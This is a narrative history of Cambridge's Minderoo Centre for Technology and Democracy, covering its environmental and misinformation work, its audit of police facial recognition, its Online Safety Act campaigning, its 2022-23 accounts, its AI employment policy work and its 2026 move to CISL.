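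The centre also held an online event on the history of the problem with Mar Hicks, a historian of technology, who was joined by the computer scientist Wendy Hall. Hicks's research showed how the British computer industry had changed by redefining its jobs in gendered terms, an example of how employers' decisions about who should do a job can matter as much as the machine itself.

### The Cost of Convenience

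The centre began its environmental work by asking what people do not see when they use a convenient digital service. It invited applications for an international workshop on the subject and accepted more than 35 participants, from countries including Australia, Singapore, Germany, Brazil and the United States. It then published *The Cost of Convenience*, a collection of twelve short essays, which it called "provocations", by academics from Perth in Australia to Calgary in Canada.

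A British graphic designer styled the collection as a zine, a kind of homemade magazine, to convey urgency. The format suited a new programme that wanted to raise questions and find collaborators. Short essays could not establish how much damage digital technology does, and the centre planned to measure AI's environmental impact the following year.

Naughton and a group of researchers made a related animated film, *Costs of Convenience – The secret life of your smartphone*, for a social science festival in the autumn of 2021. The film was about "embodied" emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making a phone, including from mining and processing its materials. Charging a phone less often saves electricity but doesn't reduce these emissions, so the film-makers urged manufacturers to make stronger environmental commitments. The foundation was likewise reluctant to put the burden on individual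 users. In November, Neff discussed the subject at a *New York Times* debate in Glasgow, held during the COP26 climate conference, on whether an obsession with technology would slow the move to a greener economy.

### Misinformation and the Royal Society

The centre was also one of many partners in *The Online Information Environment*, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published in January 2022. The report covered how the internet affects people's engagement with scientific information, and recommended measures for governments, technology platforms and universities to help people resist misinformation. The centre's annual report does not describe what its staff contributed.

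Press coverage concentrated on the recommendation against bans, with the *Financial Times* running the headline "Social media sites should not ban misleading content, UK scientists say". In its evidence on the Online Safety Bill, the centre had raised a similar concern about companies deciding what people could say. But leaving a false claim online can also do harm, especially when it concerns a vaccine or a disease, so opposing bans makes other remedies more important.

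In March 2022, Neff called for an International Panel on the Information Environment at SXSW, a technology and culture festival in Texas. She made the proposal with Phil Howard, an Oxford researcher on technology and democracy, and Tawakkol Karman, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. They wanted an independent body, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to assess the evidence and recommend standards for the online world.

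## Growth, new funders and the move to a new home, April 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the centre published an audit of how British police forces use facial recognition. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow with a computer science degree from Stanford University, wrote it under Neff's supervision. A Rotary Foundation scholarship paid for her fellowship.

### The audit of police facial recognition

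Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with a watchlist, a database of known people. Officers can run it on live video of a crowd, on old footage or on a photograph they take with a phone. Police forces value it for finding suspects and missing people. Radiya-Dixit was concerned about mistakes and people's rights. She cited a Black Caribbean festival in 2017, where the Metropolitan Police stopped many innocent people after the software misidentified them.

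She wanted regulators, campaigners and other outsiders to be able to judge what the police were doing. At the launch, recorded in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), she said that existing guidance was often too general, limited to the law or addressed only to the police. She collected requirements from legislation, court cases, the Information Commissioner's recommendations and earlier research, and turned them into questions that an outsider could score. More than 30 people and organisations gave her feedback, including the College of Policing and campaign groups such as Liberty.

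| Part of the scorecard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Law | Compliance with the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act |
| Reliability | Accuracy, including for people of colour, and sound technical practice |
| Human decisions | Officers' training, their review of matches, and accountability when people suffer harm |
| Expertise and oversight | Scrutiny by an independent ethics committee, civil society and the wider community |

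Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to three police trials. South Wales Police used live facial recognition from 2017 to 2019, and the Metropolitan Police used it in London from August 2016 to February 2019. In the third trial, from December 2021 to March 2022, South Wales officers photographed people with a phone app. All three trials failed to meet what the centre called "minimum ethical and legal standards".

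On privacy, she found that South Wales Police had used live recognition at a peaceful protest, which could discourage people from protesting. The force's watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* reported that the list also had no clear minimum for how serious an offence had to be. Radiya-Dixit concluded that the trials might have broken human rights law, which requires any interference with privacy to have a clear legal basis and be necessary in a democratic society.

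The Metropolitan Police had tested its software for racial and gender bias but did not publish the results. It also had no demographic breakdown of the people its officers stopped or arrested because of the technology, so outsiders could not check for racial profiling. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) also reported that none of the trials ensured a reliable "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the computer's answer before anyone acts on it. People harmed by a mistake had no clear way to seek redress. Independent oversight was also weak, as the ethics body for the South Wales trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. The force had not consulted the public beforehand.

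The phone trial is the most informative of these three failures because it began more than a year after the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police's live trial was unlawful, so the force had had time to improve. After that ruling, the live trial's failure on the scorecard was no surprise. The Metropolitan Police was secretive about its bias tests, so its failure doesn't show whether its software was biased.

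#### The case for a ban

The researchers also supported a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces, arguing that the law did not protect people and that the police had not met minimum standards. But those problems could equally justify better laws and stricter supervision, so the case for a ban must also show that no realistic safeguards would be enough.

At the launch, an audience member asked for an example of a use that would pass, and the speakers disagreed. Radiya-Dixit thought a pass was possible but doubted that any current use came close. Fraser Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and a former police officer, replied that some use had to be able to pass, or the audit would be "a list of ideals we know are unattainable". He thought the technology could matter as much to some areas of policing as DNA profiling had. Nour Haider, a lawyer at Privacy International,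 would have allowed it only in very restricted settings, such as checking one face against one record inside a police station.

Sampson's objection applies to the scorecard as well as to the ban. All three deployments assessed with it had failed, so nobody could yet tell whether a well-run one would pass.

#### The response

The Metropolitan Police told ITPro that it would have welcomed the chance to show the researchers its latest data. It said it had used the trial to learn before it introduced live facial recognition in January 2020, with legal and equality documents on its website. Sampson had similarly complained at the launch that people still judged the police on statistics four or five years old. This is a fair criticism of the choice of trials, although the Metropolitan Police could have answered part of the audit by publishing its bias tests. South Wales Police said that the court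 case had helped to make its use "responsible, proportionate and fair", and that it was testing further changes.

*The Guardian* was the first to report on the audit, under the headline "UK police use of live facial recognition unlawful and unethical, report finds". The headline was stronger than the centre's own wording, which said the deployments "may have infringed" privacy rights. *The Times*, Politico and Tech Monitor also covered it, and the National Police Library added the report to its collection. In June 2023 Radiya-Dixit and Neff presented the work at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

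The government did not adopt a ban. In August 2025 the Home Office announced a large expansion of live facial recognition, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. The Birmingham page describes a study that examined the same two forces' live trials and also found inadequate safeguards and oversight. South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police also use the phone app, according to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

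### Intimate images and access to data

The centre also continued the work on the Online Safety Bill that it had begun with a 2021 workshop for Parliament. In 2022 it focused on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The centre argued that such images could do great harm without meeting the standard for a crime. On 6 June it brought together 25 people from politics, industry and civil society, including two MPs, and later recommended amendments to the Bill.

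The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It made sharing an intimate image without consent an offence in England and Wales, including images that only appear to show the person, such as deepfakes. It did not make creating a deepfake an offence. The centre was one of several bodies calling for the offence to cover altered images. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, had also recommended this in July 2022.

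The centre campaigned longer, but with less success, for researchers to have access to platform data, which Neff had pressed for in 2021. In May 2022 it hosted Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's internal documents, and 200 people came to hear her. It helped to shape a letter to the government with the campaign group RESET and met civil servants. The following year it coordinated another letter to the Secretary of State, signed by 20 academics and campaigners.

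The final Act gave researchers no right to data. It required Ofcom to report on how much access they had and what restricted it, and allowed Ofcom to issue guidance afterwards. Parliament went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which let ministers set up an access scheme through regulations.

### The accounts for 2022–23

The centre's annual report for April 2022 to March 2023 includes accounts:

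| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance from the previous year | £369,876.40 |
| Minderoo Foundation | £800,000.00 |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | £105,000.00 |
| Bank interest | £7,570.22 |
| Total available | £1,282,446.62 |
| Staff | £649,221.03 |
| Travel | £17,019.77 |
| Events | £12,163.42 |
| Project expenses, including the website | £10,612.38 |
| Communications | £3,531.03 |
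| Total spent | £692,547.63 |
| Balance carried forward | £589,898.99 |

The foundation provided 88% of the year's new money, so the centre still depended heavily on it. Staff costs made up 94% of spending. The accounts list no rent or charge for university services, so the full cost of running the centre was probably higher.

The centre also took in about £220,000 more than it spent. The balance would have lasted about ten months at that year's rate of spending. Some of it was probably already committed, because the Red Cross had paid for a research programme whose researcher did not start until September 2023.

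The opening balance shows that the centre had also finished 2021–22 with money left over. The 2023–24 annual report has no accounts, so it is impossible to say how far the centre reduced its dependence on Minderoo as other funders arrived.

### What the new projects added

Four collaborations widened the centre's work from 2023. Three were much larger than the centre, and their budgets are not a measure of its income.

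| Project | Funder | Size of the whole project | The centre's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian Action Programme | Red Cross | £105,000 received in 2022–23 | Neff led it at Cambridge, with one full-time researcher |
| Digital Good Network | Economic and Social Research Council | £4 million over five years | Helped to create an index for judging digital products |
| AI4TRUST | European Union | 17 organisations | Led research on policy and "human-centred AI" |
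| Responsible AI UK | UK Research and Innovation | £31 million | Neff chaired the strategy group |

The centre has not published its share of the money from the three consortia. Its annual report describes only an advisory role for Neff in Responsible AI UK. She advised the consortium while it awarded £1.8 million to speed up existing research and £300,000 to international partnerships.

The Red Cross work took the centre into a new field. Aid organisations promise to be neutral and to help people according to need, but digital systems can put these commitments at risk. If an agency records refugees' fingerprints, for example, a government or armed group may try to obtain them. Timothy Charlton-Czaplicki worked on these problems with the Red Cross's cyberspace delegation in Luxembourg. The Red Cross also paid for a shorter study of what aid recipients think about how humanitarian organisations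 handle their data.

AI4TRUST was closer to the centre's earlier interests. Hugo Leal, who had studied conspiracy theories at CRASSH, worked on how misinformation spreads, and Stefanie Felsberger joined to work on the project full-time. She observed a leading European fact-checking organisation to find out what its staff needed and what their existing tools lacked. The centre still criticised technology companies, but it was now also helping the consortium design a system in which software would search large amounts of online material and people would judge what it found.

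Smaller grants supported work on subjects from the original plan. Louise Hickman studied "access workers", who support disabled people in their jobs, and found that employers who switch to automatic transcription often overlook consent and data protection. Hunter Vaughan worked on the carbon footprint of undersea internet cables and the environmental effects of digital film and television. For 2022–23, the centre had also promised a tool showing the environmental costs of AI and a report on "access-washing", but neither appears among the achievements in the next two annual reports.

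By March 2024 the centre counted ten core staff, up from eight, and 30 affiliates in several continents.

### The turn towards AI

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a much bigger political subject, and the centre's work changed in response. In November 2023, while the government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Neff spoke at the AI Fringe, a parallel series of events for civil society, universities and industry. In a radio interview that week, she talked about the effects AI was already having on jobs and families, which the summit was not necessarily addressing.

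The centre published a policy brief on generative AI with Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy and the university's AI programme, ai@cam. They argued that Britain could lead the world in applying AI safely and responsibly. They thought legislation would help, because companies would find it easier to adopt AI if people trusted it. In 2021 Neff had presented regulation mainly as a way to restrain powerful companies, but the brief also presented it as something that other businesses needed.

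The centre also worked with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, on concerns about how businesses might use AI. The TUC commissioned lawyers to draft an AI and employment bill. The centre reported that Neff co-chaired the bill's advisory committee of legislators, academics, unions and campaigners, which met three times in the year to March 2024, and that the centre's staff ran the committee's secretariat.

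The TUC published the draft in April 2024. It would have required employers to assess the risks of an AI system and consult workers before using it for important decisions about them. Workers could have demanded an explanation of such a decision and asked a human to reconsider it. The draft also restricted software said to read emotions, made it easier to challenge discrimination by an algorithm, and gave employees a right to disconnect outside working hours.

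The draft was a proposal from a campaigning organisation, and it had not become law when Parliament dissolved for the general election that July. The new Labour government's main employment law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, did not include the draft's system of AI risk assessments. So far, the draft's practical value has been as an example of how to turn general demands for fairness into duties that a court could enforce. The centre had found in 2021 that voluntary standards lacked such duties.

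The centre's later work also dealt with people whose jobs AI might change. For a report it published in November 2025, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain and 74 people in the book industry. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. The answers are good evidence of how worried novelists are but weaker evidence of what will happen to fiction, since novelists may know little about what readers will buy and may blame AI for a fall in income that has other causes.

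### From CRASSH to CISL

In 2023 Cambridge created the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brought together the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. CRASSH had helped to start the first two. The Minderoo centre worked on similar subjects but stayed at CRASSH, and its 2023–24 annual report does not mention the new institute.

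Neff became Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London while continuing to run the Cambridge centre, according to her profile at the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which gives no start date. She is also deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK and an associate director of the Digital Good Network. These posts give a small centre good connections, but they must limit the time she can spend on it.

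On 20 July 2026 the centre announced its move to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), a part of the university that works with companies, financial institutions and governments. The Minderoo Foundation supported the move with a new gift of £3 million over three years, an average of £1 million a year. Before allowing for inflation, that is a quarter more than the foundation paid in 2022–23. There appears to be no public information on how the centre paid its core staff between the end of the original five-year funding and the new gift.

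#### Working with business

The biggest change is in whom the centre is supposed to help. In its 2023–24 report, the centre said it had been founded "to shift the balance of power around digital technologies". The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL, 2026) said the partnership was meant to help businesses "navigate the AI transition". The gift is still meant to support research that informs policy and strengthens democratic institutions, and Neff described CISL as "another avenue" for putting research to use. But CISL's announcement does not mention the power of technology companies, which was the centre's original subject.

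The centre can work with business and remain just as critical of technology companies. A bank or retailer that buys an AI system has its own reasons to want the seller to disclose how the system works. The centre's environmental research also fits well at CISL, probably better than it did in a humanities institute.

A conflict is more likely over how businesses themselves use AI. The TUC's draft bill would have imposed new duties on employers, who make up a large part of the centre's new audience. If the centre supports a similar law again, it may have to argue against companies that its host wants to keep as partners. The new gift offers some protection because it comes from the foundation and not from CISL's corporate clients, but it lasts only three years.

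Students and local campaigners have objected to CISL's ties with controversial companies, and some call its work "greenwashing", according to The Cambridge Student's *Sustainable Fighter Jets?*. The centre could face the same problem with AI if a company used its connection with Cambridge to look responsible without changing much. It could guard against this by publishing research that embarrasses a partner when the evidence supports it.

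CISL promised new initiatives on "sustainable AI economies" in the near future. Neither organisation appears to have announced one by early December 2026, so there is no joint work yet by which to judge the move.
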